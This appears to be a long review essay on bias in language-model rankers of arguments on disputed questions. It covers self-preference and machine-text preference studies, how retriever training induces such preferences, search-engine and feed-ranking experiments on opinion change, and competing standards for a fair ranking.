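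The ranker's place in the process largely explains the conflict between relevance and style. Wan and colleagues used pages that varied in how directly they addressed the question. A reranker works on a short list that a search has already filtered for relevance, so its texts vary less in relevance, and other differences have more influence on the order. Relevance can therefore be the strongest factor across the whole web but have little effect on the order of the twenty arguments left after filtering.

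Relevance is also related to style. Argument D mentions neither bottles nor a ban, because its author assumes that readers know what the discussion is about. Formal writers tend to restate the question before answering it. If restating the question makes a text seem more relevant, a ranker could disadvantage casual writers even if it has no preference for formal language itself.

### Machine-written text

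Other language models now write much of the text that rankers read, and several experiments have found that models choose such text more often than people do. In 2025 Laurito and colleagues asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. They used five models as both writers and selectors. The five selectors chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77% to 95% of trials, while people chose GPT-4's 36% of the time.

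One might suspect that each model recognises and favours its own prose. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this by reanalysing the same data, with the rule

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ·[i = j] + error.

Here y_ij is how often selector j chose the text of writer i over the human text. The term μ is the overall level, a_i measures how attractive writer i's texts are to everyone, and b_j measures how much selector j favors machine-written text in general. The bracket equals 1 when writer and selector are the same model and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra preference for a model's own text. For product descriptions, models chose their own text over the human one in 78.8% of trials and another model's text over the human one in 77.5%, so γ is 1.3 percentage points.

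The self-preference premium γ was 1.9 points across all three kinds of text. To test whether this could be chance, Žatuchin shuffled which selector counted as "self" for each writer, in all 120 possible ways. The premium was at least as large as the real one in 17 of the 120, so the real premium was not statistically significant. The data would almost certainly have revealed a premium of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2 points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer bears on its business.

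Other studies of self-preference have had mixed results. According to Žatuchin's review, Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of equal quality and found that eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. Several groups have reported that judges favour models from their own family by 3 to 12 points. Together, these results suggest that the larger risk for a ranker of arguments is a general preference for machine-written prose, which switching to a ranker from a different company would do little to reduce.

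The preference doesn't appear in every task. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs from search, then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to grade their relevance. The rewritten passages got slightly more low grades than the originals. RankT5, a reranker built on an earlier language model, gave most passages nearly the same score before and after rewriting, and the few changes were evenly split between increases and decreases.

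The most likely reason for the difference is that the models had to answer different questions. Whether a passage answers a query depends on the information it contains, which rewriting mostly preserves, while the appeal of a product description depends partly on its prose. An instruction to pick "the best arguments" seems closer to judging appeal, and an instruction to pick "arguments that address the question" seems closer to judging whether a passage answers a query. None of these studies compared the two instructions on the same texts, so this explanation is a guess.

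Balog and colleagues did find another kind of favouritism, in which a language model used as a judge favoured rankings made by language models. They compared these rankings with a perfect ranking built from human relevance grades. On one set of queries, the perfect ranking had an nDCG of 0.892 under human grades, and the best model's ranking had 0.747. Under grades from Gemini 1.5 Pro, the perfect ranking had 0.864 and the model's had 0.947. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, since a ranking made from human grades is bound to do best on human grades. Still, a team that checks its ranker with another language model may get a high score because the two models share preferences.

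### How training data can teach the preference

The cause is clearest for retrievers that use embeddings. Developers usually train them on a collection such as MS MARCO, which pairs search queries with passages that people marked as relevant. The retriever learns to score these passages above others. If they also tend to be more fluent, the retriever can reduce its errors by rewarding fluency as well as meaning.

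Two studies from 2026 traced the preference for machine-written text to this step by testing the same retrievers before and after it. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, mixed human-written passages with Llama 2 rewrites of them. Before training on MS MARCO, the retriever Contriever scored 27.7 out of 100 on scientific claims for putting the right human-written passage first, and 22.7 for the right machine-written one. After training, it scored 24.0 for human-written passages and 31.0 for machine-written ones. Other untrained retrievers had mixed preferences that depended on the texts. Training on machine-written passages also produced a strong preference for such text, and this could become a wider problem as more machine-written text enters training collections.

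Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, ran a broader test of three retrievers on 14 collections. The retrievers favoured machine-written text in 16 of the 42 combinations of retriever and collection before training on MS MARCO, and in 38 afterwards. Training made this preference more common but weakened it in several combinations where it already existed, so the researchers overstate the result when they write that all three retrievers shifted consistently towards machine-written text.

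Such a retriever scores a text by multiplying the embeddings of query and text, number by number, and adding up the products:

s(q, d) = h(q) · h(d).

If a language model's rewrite shifts a text's embedding by δ, the text's score changes by h(q) · δ. Huang and colleagues found that δ points in a similar direction for texts from different collections. That direction resembles the average difference between relevant and irrelevant passages in the training data. Training raises scores along this direction, so a text that moves along it scores higher even if it has not become more relevant.

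It is less clear exactly what the retrievers pick up. Predictability is a common suggestion, but it is at most a small part of the explanation. Researchers measure it as perplexity, which is lower when a language model can more easily guess the next word. Machine-written texts are more predictable than human ones, and Huang and colleagues found that relevant training passages are also more predictable than the rest. But the correlation between perplexity and retrieval scores was only −0.02 to −0.03, which accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retriever's own internal representations and found that it matched relevance about as often as chance.

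Length doesn't explain the preference either. The machine-written versions were often shorter, but the trained retrievers still preferred them when the researchers made them longer than the originals.

Retrievers could learn other preferences the same way they learned to favour machine-written prose. Xion and Nejdl cite work by Cao and colleagues in which retrievers favoured formal writing. If people rarely marked slangy passages as relevant, a retriever could learn to avoid slang, and a text like D might then never reach the language model that reranks the passages.

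### From papers and passages to disputed arguments

Few of these experiments used arguments on disputed questions, which are the texts that matter here. The emotion study and the ChangeMyView study used real ones, and Wan and colleagues used web pages about such questions. The graded essays were also argumentative, but the researchers wrote them. The emails, conference papers, product descriptions and most of the search passages were not part of any dispute.

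The findings on retrievers apply most directly to ranking arguments, because one of the 14 collections is Touché, the benchmark of debate-site arguments. On Touché, all five retrievers known mainly for training on relevance data favoured machine-written versions, three of them significantly. TAS-B had the strongest preference, with machine-written arguments making up about 62% of its top five when higher places count for more. Among five general-purpose embedding models, one significantly favoured machine-written arguments and two significantly favoured human-written ones. A company's choice of retriever can therefore determine whether its rankings favour machine-written or human-written arguments.

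The peer-review results are harder to apply to ranking arguments. A reviewer model reads a long paper with methods and results, which should limit the influence of tone. A ranker reading a thirty-word argument has much less to judge besides the wording, so tone could matter more. On the other hand, academic reviewers are supposed to look for claims that the evidence clearly supports, and a ranker may have no such standard.

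The models in most of these studies scored texts one at a time, which also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident papers 0.4 points more on average, while its scores for a single unchanged paper typically varied by about 0.5 points from run to run. Chance could therefore easily outweigh the effect of tone in any one comparison, but over thousands of rankings the random variation averages out and the preference remains.

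None of the rewriting experiments had a model choose from a pool of texts on both sides of a dispute. They can show that a ranker is likely to favor a style, but not how that preference interacts with a text's stance. Measuring the interaction requires a test that pairs each stance with each style.

### When style favours one side

A preference for a style can disadvantage a side without any preference about the question itself. Suppose a ranker picks from a pool of 100 equally good arguments, 50 for a ban on bottled water and 50 against it. In the camp for the ban, 30 arguments are formal and 20 informal. In the camp against it, 15 are formal and 35 informal. The ranker selects 15% of formal arguments and 5% of informal ones, whichever side they take. The expected number of places is then

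- for the ban: 30 × 0.15 + 20 × 0.05 = 5.5
- against the ban: 15 × 0.15 + 35 × 0.05 = 4.0

The camp for the ban gets 58% of the places with 50% of the pool, an over-representation of about 8 percentage points. The difference of 1.5 places is the size of each camp (50), times the difference in their shares of formal texts (0.6 − 0.3), times the difference between the selection rates for formal and informal texts (0.15 − 0.05). If either of these differences is zero, the skew disappears, so even a strong preference for formal prose doesn't affect the balance when both camps write alike. When their styles differ, a weak preference can skew the balance a lot. The split could reach at most 67 to 33, if the ranker never chose an informal argument, because the camps have 30 and 15 formal texts.

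A matched-pair test for stance would detect no problem here, as with the earlier ranker that favoured household costs and waste. A company could truthfully say that its system does not rank arguments by which side they are on.

The closest real evidence is *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the earlier audit of social media posts. It used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people who had stated their age, gender, education, political views and other characteristics in a survey. As in the earlier audit, three models chose ten posts out of 100. In the main test, they saw only the text of the posts.

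The models favoured longer, more negative and more opinionated posts, and above all posts about news and social issues. When they were told simply to rank the posts, the share about news and social issues was 27.6 percentage points higher among the posts they selected than among those they rejected. The share of posts about these subjects ranges from 15.3% among people aged 18 to 24 to 48.7% among those aged 65 and over. As a result, people aged 65 and over wrote a share of the selected posts that was 3.5 points higher than their share of the rejected ones, while the share for those aged 25 to 34 was 2.7 points lower.

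The measured features explain only part of the inequality. When the researchers controlled for topic, length, sentiment and similar features, the differences between groups shrank by a median of about a third, and 25 of the 78 significant differences were no longer significant. The rest of the inequality may come from aspects of language that the researchers did not measure, or the models may infer something about the author from the text. Telling the models outright who the authors were changed little once the models could also see likes and follower counts.

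The instruction also affects how much the models favor a style or topic. The oldest group's advantage rose to 11.5 points when the models had to pick posts likely to provoke debate, but became a disadvantage of 1.7 points when they had to pick posts likely to become popular.

The results for political views complicate the earlier finding that models favour left-leaning authors. The first audit relied on language models' guesses about authors' leanings and found that right-leaning authors were disadvantaged. With self-reported leanings, the left gained 3.8 points and the right 2.6, while centrists lost 4.9. A preference for opinionated posts about public affairs would produce this pattern if people on the left and right write more of them than centrists do. With controls for content, the right's advantage was no longer significant for any model, but the left's remained for all three. Pagan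 and colleagues describe the result for the right as an aversion that content largely explains, although their averages show a gain.

The sample was older and more centrist than Twitter/X as a whole, so these figures don't show which camp would gain on the platform itself. Given the same six instructions, models from the same three companies gave right-leaning authors fewer places in one pool and more in another. This difference is hard to explain by a fixed bias against one side, but would be expected if much of the skew depends on what each camp happens to write and how.

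## How the order of arguments affects readers

A ranker that puts one side on top can change what people believe only if they read from the top and take in what they read. Most of the evidence comes from search engine experiments in which researchers set the order of the results and measured people's opinions before and after. Language models didn't produce these lists, but readers usually can't tell what produced a list, so the findings are still relevant to rankings made by models.

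### The search engine manipulation effect

In 2015 Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on undecided voters, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate. The first three each had 102 participants in San Diego. Participants read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. Hardly any of them knew the candidates beforehand. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine with 30 real results, six to a page, and voted again.

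All participants could open the same 30 web pages. One group saw the pages that favoured Gillard first, then the neutral ones, then those that favoured Abbott. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. In the second and third experiments, the researchers disguised the skew by moving one result that favoured the other candidate onto the first page, in fourth and third place respectively.

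Their main measure compares the number of people in the two skewed groups who chose the favoured candidate before the search, x, with the number afterwards, x′:

vote manipulation power = (x′ − x) / x.

In the first experiment, the number rose from 31 to 46 of 68 people, a net gain of 15 people, or 22 percentage points. This is a 48.4% increase relative to the original 31 people, rather than the share of all voters who switched.

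The fourth experiment, which tested the same disguised lists as the third on 2,100 Americans online, is much stronger evidence. About 45% of each group shown a skewed list supported Gillard at the start. After the search, 70% of those who saw the order favouring her would vote for her, compared with 33% of those who saw the order favouring Abbott. Participants were randomly assigned to the lists, so the order must have caused nearly all of this gap.

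The fifth experiment took place during India's 2014 election, with 2,150 undecided voters who knew the three main candidates well. The increase was only 10.6%. If each candidate started with about a third of the participants, that is a gain of roughly 3.5 percentage points. Epstein and Robertson also report an increase of 19.8% after removing 56 people who had reacted against the favoured candidate. Excluding people because they moved the wrong way inflates any effect, so 10.6% is the more reliable figure.

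In the large American experiment, only 8.6% of those who saw a skewed list made comments that showed they had noticed the skew. The favoured candidate gained 45.0% among them, compared with 36.3% among the rest. The first group had only 120 people, so the difference may be due to chance, but noticing the skew didn't cancel its effect.

### From candidates to issues

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same design for three issues: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. The data are from March 2016 and cover 1,137 participants, all of whom had said they held no strong beliefs on the issue. The table covers only the participants who saw skewed lists, and its last column gives the net gain as a share of those participants.

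| Experiment | People | Chose favoured side before | After | Relative increase | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 68 | 31 | 46 | 48.4% | 22 points |
| San Diego, fourth result swapped | 68 | 30 | 49 | 63.3% | 28 points |
| San Diego, third result swapped | 68 | 30 | 41 | 36.7% | 16 points |
| US online, third result swapped | 1,400 | 701 | 961 | 37.1% | 19 points |
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 | 155 | 25.0% | 13 points |
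| Fracking | 286 | 136 | 178 | 30.9% | 15 points |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 | 159 | 17.8% | 10 points |

Some of these gains may come from the articles themselves rather than their order. The control group on fracking read a list that alternated between the sides and still moved 0.73 points against fracking on an 11-point scale. Comparing the two skewed groups removes this problem and shows that order did matter. They started 0.11 points apart and ended 2.35 apart.

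Epstein's group produced many of the results in this line of work. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from 2025, is by its own count the 13th study in the series. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, Epstein and Flores (2024) found that the order of videos on an imitation of YouTube also shifted voting preferences, especially when the "up next" video favoured one candidate. Other researchers have reported similar effects of search results on beliefs about vaccines and medical treatments. But Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) point out in *This Is Not What We Ordered* that in all the earlier studies, one view had a majority on the first page. Readers might therefore have adopted either the view that came first or the view they saw most.

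### Ten results, five on each side

To separate these explanations, Draws and colleagues showed 364 people a single page of ten results, five on each side. Each participant held a mild view on one of five questions, such as whether bottled water should be banned. More than half of them got the question of whether obesity is a disease. The results appeared in one of three orders, ranging from well mixed to extreme, where all five results on one side came first. Half of the lists favoured one side and half favoured the other. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

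Seventy percent of the participants changed their answer on a seven-point scale, but the size of the change did not differ significantly between the three orders (p = 0.19). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 8.56 times as likely if order made no difference as if it did. Draws and colleagues conclude that order alone is unlikely to explain the search engine manipulation effect.

Their main test could easily have missed a real effect, because it ignored the direction of each change in opinion. Suppose 100 people each move one point, 50 towards a ban on bottled water and 50 away from it. If a skewed list makes that 65 towards and 35 away, the average size of the change is still one point, but average opinion has moved 0.3 points towards a ban. The researchers used absolute changes because the effects of lists favouring opposite sides would otherwise cancel out. Counting each change as towards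 or away from the side the list favoured would have solved that problem and kept the direction.

They did look at the direction of opinion change in a further analysis they had not planned. In the table, positive numbers mean people became more supportive.

| Order | Supporting results among clicks, supporters first | Supporting results among clicks, opponents first | Attitude change, supporters first | Attitude change, opponents first |
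|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little skew | 53% | 49% | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Moderate skew | 66% | 44% | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| Extreme skew | 74% | 32% | +0.50 | −0.17 |

With the extreme order, attitudes in the two groups ended up 0.67 points further apart (p = 0.01). The published test result implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.2 points. This comparison was unplanned, which makes it weaker evidence, but the gap in attitudes grew steadily as the order became more skewed, and so did the gap in what people clicked.

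Order therefore seems to work mainly by affecting what people read. Among the 77 participants who read equally many results from each side, the side shown first had no significant effect on their views (p = 0.85). If earlier arguments carried more weight, these readers' views should have shifted towards that side. The group is too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Why the two findings are compatible

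In the San Diego experiments, people who stopped after the first page had seen six results, of which five or all six favored one candidate. The case for the other candidate was at least one click away. In the experiment by Draws and colleagues, both sides appeared on the page that everyone saw.

People also differ in how much they already know when they search. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar Australian candidates has almost nothing else to go on, whereas people with views on an issue have their own reasons. In the large American experiment, the favoured candidate gained 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. The Indian voters shifted even less. Of the three issues that Epstein and Li tested, opinions shifted least on sexual orientation, where participants were by far the most familiar with the arguments.

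The remaining disagreement between the two research groups is smaller than their conclusions suggest. In the experiments by Epstein and Li, the skewed lists pushed the two groups of participants apart by 19% to 25% of the length of the rating scale. In the experiment by Draws and colleagues, the extreme order pushed them apart by 11%. One would expect a smaller effect when the other side's arguments are further down the same page instead of several pages away.

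### People who click and people who don't

If order works through reading, it shouldn't move people who read nothing. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, seem to have found exactly this. American adults rated their agreement with a position from −3 to 3, saw up to ten search results, and then rated it again. Chance decided whether the results came in the most balanced or the most one-sided order, according to a score called DUO that the researchers had developed. They then estimated

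final opinion = β₀ + β₁ × first opinion + β₂ × skew + error,

where the sign of the skew shows which side the list favoured. A positive β₂ means that opinions moved towards that side.

| Articles | People counted | Cases | β₂ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the web | everyone | 225 | 0.140 | 0.253 |
| From the web | those who clicked | 99 | 0.392 | 0.036 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | everyone | 200 | 0.059 | 0.673 |
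| Written by GPT-3.5 | those who clicked | 19 | 0.255 | 0.566 |

Ziems and colleagues conclude that their score helps predict opinion change when people click on an article. The causal claim is weaker than it looks because people decide whether to click after seeing the list, and the list may influence that decision. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but the people who click on an article in one list may differ from those who click on an article in the other.

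Comparing only the people who click can show an effect when the lists have none. Suppose 100 people see a list that favours a ban on bottled water and another 100 see one that opposes it. In each group, 50 people are moving one point towards a ban and 50 are moving one point away, regardless of which list they see. But people click more when the top results match the direction they are moving in. In the first group, 40 of those moving towards a ban click and 10 of those moving away do. In the second group, these numbers are reversed. Among those who click, average opinion therefore moves 0.6 points towards a ban in the first group and 0.6 points away in the second, even though the lists changed nobody's opinion. Adjusting for people's initial opinions, as Ziems and colleagues did, would not remove the error, because two people with the same initial opinion can be moving in different directions.

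Only the comparison that includes everyone keeps the benefit of random assignment. The effect in that comparison was not significant, but this doesn't rule one out. If a list changes only the minds of people who click, and 44% click whatever the order, an effect of 0.32 points among them would appear as 0.14 in the whole sample. The sample was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably. A better test would have everyone open at least one article, or would identify habitual clickers before they see the list.

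### People with strong views

All the search experiments so far, except the one by Ziems and colleagues, excluded people who had already made up their minds. In *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) recruited 257 people who all held strong opinions on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. Participants searched through 40 results, ten to a page. The order was always biased against the participant's own view, either slightly or heavily.

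The heavy skew made people's clicks less varied, as measured by the Shannon index, which is 0 when every click goes to the same stance and rises as clicks spread across stances. The index averaged 0.47 with the slight skew and 0.28 with the heavy one (p < 0.001), because more of the clicks went to opposing articles. So even people with firm opinions partly followed the order instead of searching for articles that agreed with them. Searches, clicks, pages visited and time spent did not differ significantly between conditions.

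Forty-nine people, or 19%, clicked on nothing. About two-thirds of them had seen the heavily skewed list. They made up roughly a quarter of the people shown that list, compared with an eighth of those shown the other. Cau and Tintarev suspect a backfire effect, in which people reject what contradicts them. But people can leave a page without becoming more convinced of their own view, and participants had to spend only one minute on the search. The researchers asked about attitudes again at the end, but their paper doesn't report the results, so the study is evidence only about what people read.

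### Hostile posts in a live feed

Search experiments last a few minutes, and people know they are in a study about a topic. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed what people saw during their ordinary use of X. The details below come from an earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

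In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could reorder their "For You" feed. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features, which made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts far down the feed for a week in one experiment and added more of them for a week in the other. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed.

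At the end, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. People also felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder while using the feed with more, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Almost three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

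The effects are real but uncertain in size, since both intervals nearly include zero. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other only 23% more, yet their feelings changed by about the same amount. Either adding a few posts has a disproportionately large effect, or chance made one of the estimates too high or too low.

The study also changed more than the order of posts. Posts moved so far down that hardly anyone reached them had almost no exposure, even though they stayed in the pool. "We didn't remove anything," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University. The other group received posts taken from other participants' feeds, so its pool did change. As with search, the effect probably came from which posts people saw.

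Other changes to feeds have had less effect. Piccardi and colleagues cite large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election that found no evidence that showing posts in time order or changing how much people saw from sources on their own side affected polarisation. How people feel about the opposing party may depend more on how hostile posts are than on the balance between sides.

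### Rankings made by a language model

None of these experiments tested a ranker with the preferences that earlier sections describe. The feed experiment came closest because a language model scored the posts, but it scored them for hostility, and the researchers decided how to use the scores. The effect sizes also can't be applied directly to those rankers. Epstein and Robertson gave one candidate at least five of the first six places, while the 14.4-point skew that Pagan and colleagues found under "Rank these posts" amounts to one or two posts in a list of ten. A skew that mild would probably affect each reader much less.

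The effect of a ranker's order depends on where readers stop. If a page shows every argument and people read them all, the order is unlikely to change opinions much. If it shows only the top three of a hundred, the ranking determines which arguments people see. Chatbots that answer first and list their sources below may increase the ranker's influence. In an experiment reported in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), people who saw an answer box with their search results opened an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25 without one. Readers who open fewer sources depend more on the few used in the model's answer.

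Small effects can still matter when one ranker serves a whole country. Suppose a tenth of voters are undecided, and all of them use rankers that favour the same candidate. A gain of 3.5 points among them, as in India, would add 0.35 points to that candidate's share of the total vote. Epstein and Robertson give the winning margin in Australia's 2010 election as 0.24%. This calculation assumes that the effect lasts until election day, which their experiments didn't test. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, argues that repeated exposure to content with the same bias can cause increasingly large shifts.

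A personalised ranker doesn't push everyone the same way. Two of the three models that Ghasemian and colleagues tested favoured the viewer's own side and also promoted conspiratorial or extreme videos to people who had watched such videos before. The study examined the lists but didn't measure their effect on viewers. The search experiments provide little evidence of that effect, since they mostly used undecided participants or, in Cau and Tintarev's case, lists that leaned against the reader. People who already agree with the top results may not change sides, but they may become more certain or see fewer of the opposing arguments.

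A ranker can also affect readers without favouring a side. When Pagan and colleagues asked for posts that would draw the most likes and comments, all three models chose more toxic ones. The experiment on X suggests that a feed ranked this way could make people colder towards the other party, even if it gave both parties equal exposure.

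## What a fair ranking of a contested question could mean

Experiments can show which texts a language model favours and how a list affects its readers, but not what the list should look like. That depends on which standard of fairness is used, and at least six have defenders.

Suppose a ranker has a pool of 100 arguments about banning bottled water, 70 for a ban and 30 against, and the page has room for ten. In a poll, 45% of the public supports a ban and 55% opposes it. Among researchers who study waste and water supply, 90% support it and 10% oppose it. The ranker returns seven arguments for the ban and three against.

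| Standard | Places for and against the ban | Lean of a 7–3 page by this standard |
|---|---|---|
| Match the pool | 7 and 3 | none |
| Give each side equal room | 5 and 5 | 20 points towards the ban |
| Match public opinion | 4.5 and 5.5 | 25 points towards the ban |
| Weight by expert evidence | 9 and 1 | 20 points against the ban |
| Judge quality, whichever the side | no fixed split | depends on the arguments |
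| Let the reader choose | no fixed split | depends on the request |

The same page is perfect by one standard, too favourable to the ban by two others and too hostile to it by a fourth.

### Six standards

A ranker that matches the pool adds no lean of its own. Every argument has the same 10% chance of a place, and an auditor can check the result by counting, without deciding who is right. Its weakness is that the pool reflects who writes most. If a campaign group used a language model to add 100 arguments against the ban, all repeating points already in the pool, the share for the ban would fall from 70% to 35%.

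Giving each side equal room removes the advantage of submitting more arguments, and it suits undecided readers who need to hear both cases. But the ranker must then treat individual arguments unequally. With five places per side, an argument against the ban has a 17% chance of selection and an argument for it has 7%. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) describes the same conflict at a newspaper that randomly picks one presidential candidate to interview, from two Democrats and four Republicans. The newspaper can't be neutral both between candidates and between parties. If it draws from all six candidates, each has a one-in-six chance, but the interview is twice as likely to go to a Republican as to a Democrat. If it draws a party first and then a candidate from that party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican has a one-in-eight chance.

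Equal room can also mean an equal number of places or equal exposure. If attention falls with position at the rate nDCG usually assumes, the three arguments against the ban get 47% of the page's exposure if they hold the top three places and 20% if they hold the bottom three. Reordering the 7–3 page could therefore bring it close to equal exposure without changing any text.

Matching public opinion stops a small, busy group from crowding out a view that most people hold. Of the standards that set a fixed split, it is the only one that favours the ban's opponents in the example. But a popular view can be false, and opinions depend partly on what people read. If rankings influence opinion, a ranker that follows the polls also helps to shape them. Most questions have no poll, and where polls exist, their results may differ between countries.

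Weighting by expert evidence helps most when readers can't check the claims themselves. The main objection is that experts have authority only over what they study, which may be just part of the question. The number of experts who hold a view is also a poor measure of the evidence for it. If 97% of researchers accept a claim, a proportional share for the opposing view on a page of ten arguments would be 0.3 of a place, which is impossible, and the evidence may be strong enough to justify leaving that view out.

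Judging arguments by quality, regardless of side, is probably closest to what most people mean by a good answer. This standard doesn't set the split in advance. The pool splits 7 to 3 in favor of the ban, so the ten best arguments will too, on average, if the same share of each side's arguments is good. If opponents of the ban wrote six of the ten best, the page should show four arguments for it and six against, and even a 10 to 0 split can be right.

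This freedom makes the standard hard to check. A page that favours one side may reflect the arguments themselves or the ranker's preferences, and the balance between sides doesn't show which. Language models' ratings of quality agree only moderately with people's, and they tend to be lower for informal or heavily hedged texts, so a bias could easily be mistaken for a judgement of quality. When one argument is more logical and another more persuasive, even a perfect judge has to decide which matters more.

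The remaining standard is to let the reader choose, for instance between equal room and the best arguments against their own view. No company then has to decide what is fair for millions of people. Grimmelmann, in *Speech Engines*, takes a related view of search engines as advisors that help users achieve their own, varied goals. However, many readers will probably never change the setting, so whoever picks the default picks a standard for them. Others will choose to see only their own side. (Rewarding texts that people in opposing camps both approve of is a way to correct a ranking, and it doesn't determine how much room each side should get.)

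### False balance and its reverse

False balance means presenting two sides as similarly credible when the evidence strongly favours one. On a settled question of fact, giving both sides equal room creates false balance. In an extreme case described by Phillips-Brown, Google's top result for "did the Holocaust happen?" in December 2016 was a Holocaust denial page from the neo-Nazi group Stormfront. Google, which later stopped showing the page, explained that its algorithms ranked pages by relevance. By that standard the result was correct, because "no" is as relevant to the question as "yes". Equal room would have given denial half the results. Only a standard that takes truth into account gives a reason to rank such a page low.

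The reverse mistake is to treat a dispute about values as settled fact. A ranker would make this mistake if it gave arguments for the ban nine places out of ten because 90% of the researchers support it. Their work may show how many bottles a ban would keep out of landfill, but it can't show that this benefit is worth the loss of choice for shoppers. On that question, a researcher's preference counts for no more than anyone else's.

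False balance makes a settled question look open. The opposite error, making an open question look settled, may be harder for readers to notice, since they can examine and reject a bad argument on the page but can't tell that a good one is missing if they never knew about it.

### Telling factual questions from value questions

A practical way to tell an empirical question from a question of values is to imagine that both sides agree on every measurable consequence of each option, then ask whether they would still disagree. That agreement would settle whether a ban would reduce plastic waste, so that question is empirical, but people might disagree as much as before about whether the state should restrict what shops sell, which makes that a question of values.

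Whether a question is empirical or about values doesn't settle how to rank the answers. Some empirical questions are open because studies conflict or nobody has done them, and a fair page should then show the range of serious answers. Some value questions are closed in practice because almost everyone agrees. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) assumed this in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, which tested how chatbots handle political questions. They expected direct answers, without a survey of viewpoints, to 48 questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 68.8%. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o labelled all the answers, including its own, and agreement in a small human check was only 75%. Still, the two models apparently differed in which questions they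 treated as open.

Most political disputes involve both facts and values. Each of the four arguments about bottled water rests on a factual claim, such as D's claim that customers would switch to cola, and on an assumption about what matters.

A ranker could handle mixed questions by checking factual premises against expert evidence and giving each side's conclusion equal room. Suppose nearly all the researchers agree that a ban would cut plastic waste, and six of the 30 opposing arguments deny it. The ranker would place those six lower, along with any argument for the ban that relies on an equally weak claim. It would not lower the other 24 opposing arguments, which are about cost, choice and emergencies. It would then pick five arguments from each side, so expert evidence would affect which opposing arguments appear, but not how many.

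This approach has limits. If nearly all of one side's arguments depend on a false claim, the question is mainly empirical and the two sides should no longer get equal room. Someone also has to sort the questions and judge the evidence, and partisans will dispute both. Fisher and colleagues find that a fixed decision tree for choosing how a chatbot should respond works for "Where can I vote?" but is hard to apply to "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people can interpret the questions in the tree differently.

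### Balanced partisans or neutral texts

Balancing the sides is different from preferring texts that take no side. A page with five arguments for the ban and five against is balanced, but a page of ten cautious overviews could also be called balanced. A measure that averages stance gives both pages a score of zero. Ziems and colleagues designed the DUO score to reward a spread of perspectives, so a page of near-identical overviews can't count as a good mix.

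Overviews save time and are safer for someone who reads only one text. But the writer of an overview has chosen which points to mention, and may state a case less well than someone who believes it. A ranker that places overviews higher also disadvantages writers with firm views. Fisher and colleagues point out that a moderate position is a political position, so filling the page with moderate texts isn't neutral either.

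A ranker can do well on one of these aims and badly on the other. It might give the two camps equal room but leave out everyone in between, or choose only moderate texts and so leave out both camps' strongest arguments. A developer who promises "balance" should specify which aim they mean.

### The search-neutrality debate

Lawyers argued about many of these problems long before language models ranked arguments. In June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and the British price-comparison site Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s. It still ranked high on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine. The site's founders then started a campaign for "search neutrality".

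Legal scholars already disagreed about bias in search engines. Goldman, in *Search Engine Bias and the Demise of Search Engine Utopianism*, argued that bias is a beneficial result of selecting content for users. Bracha and Pasquale (2007), in *Federal Search Commission?*, argued for some regulation of search engines' power to manipulate their results, and said that the US Constitution's protection of free speech doesn't forbid it.

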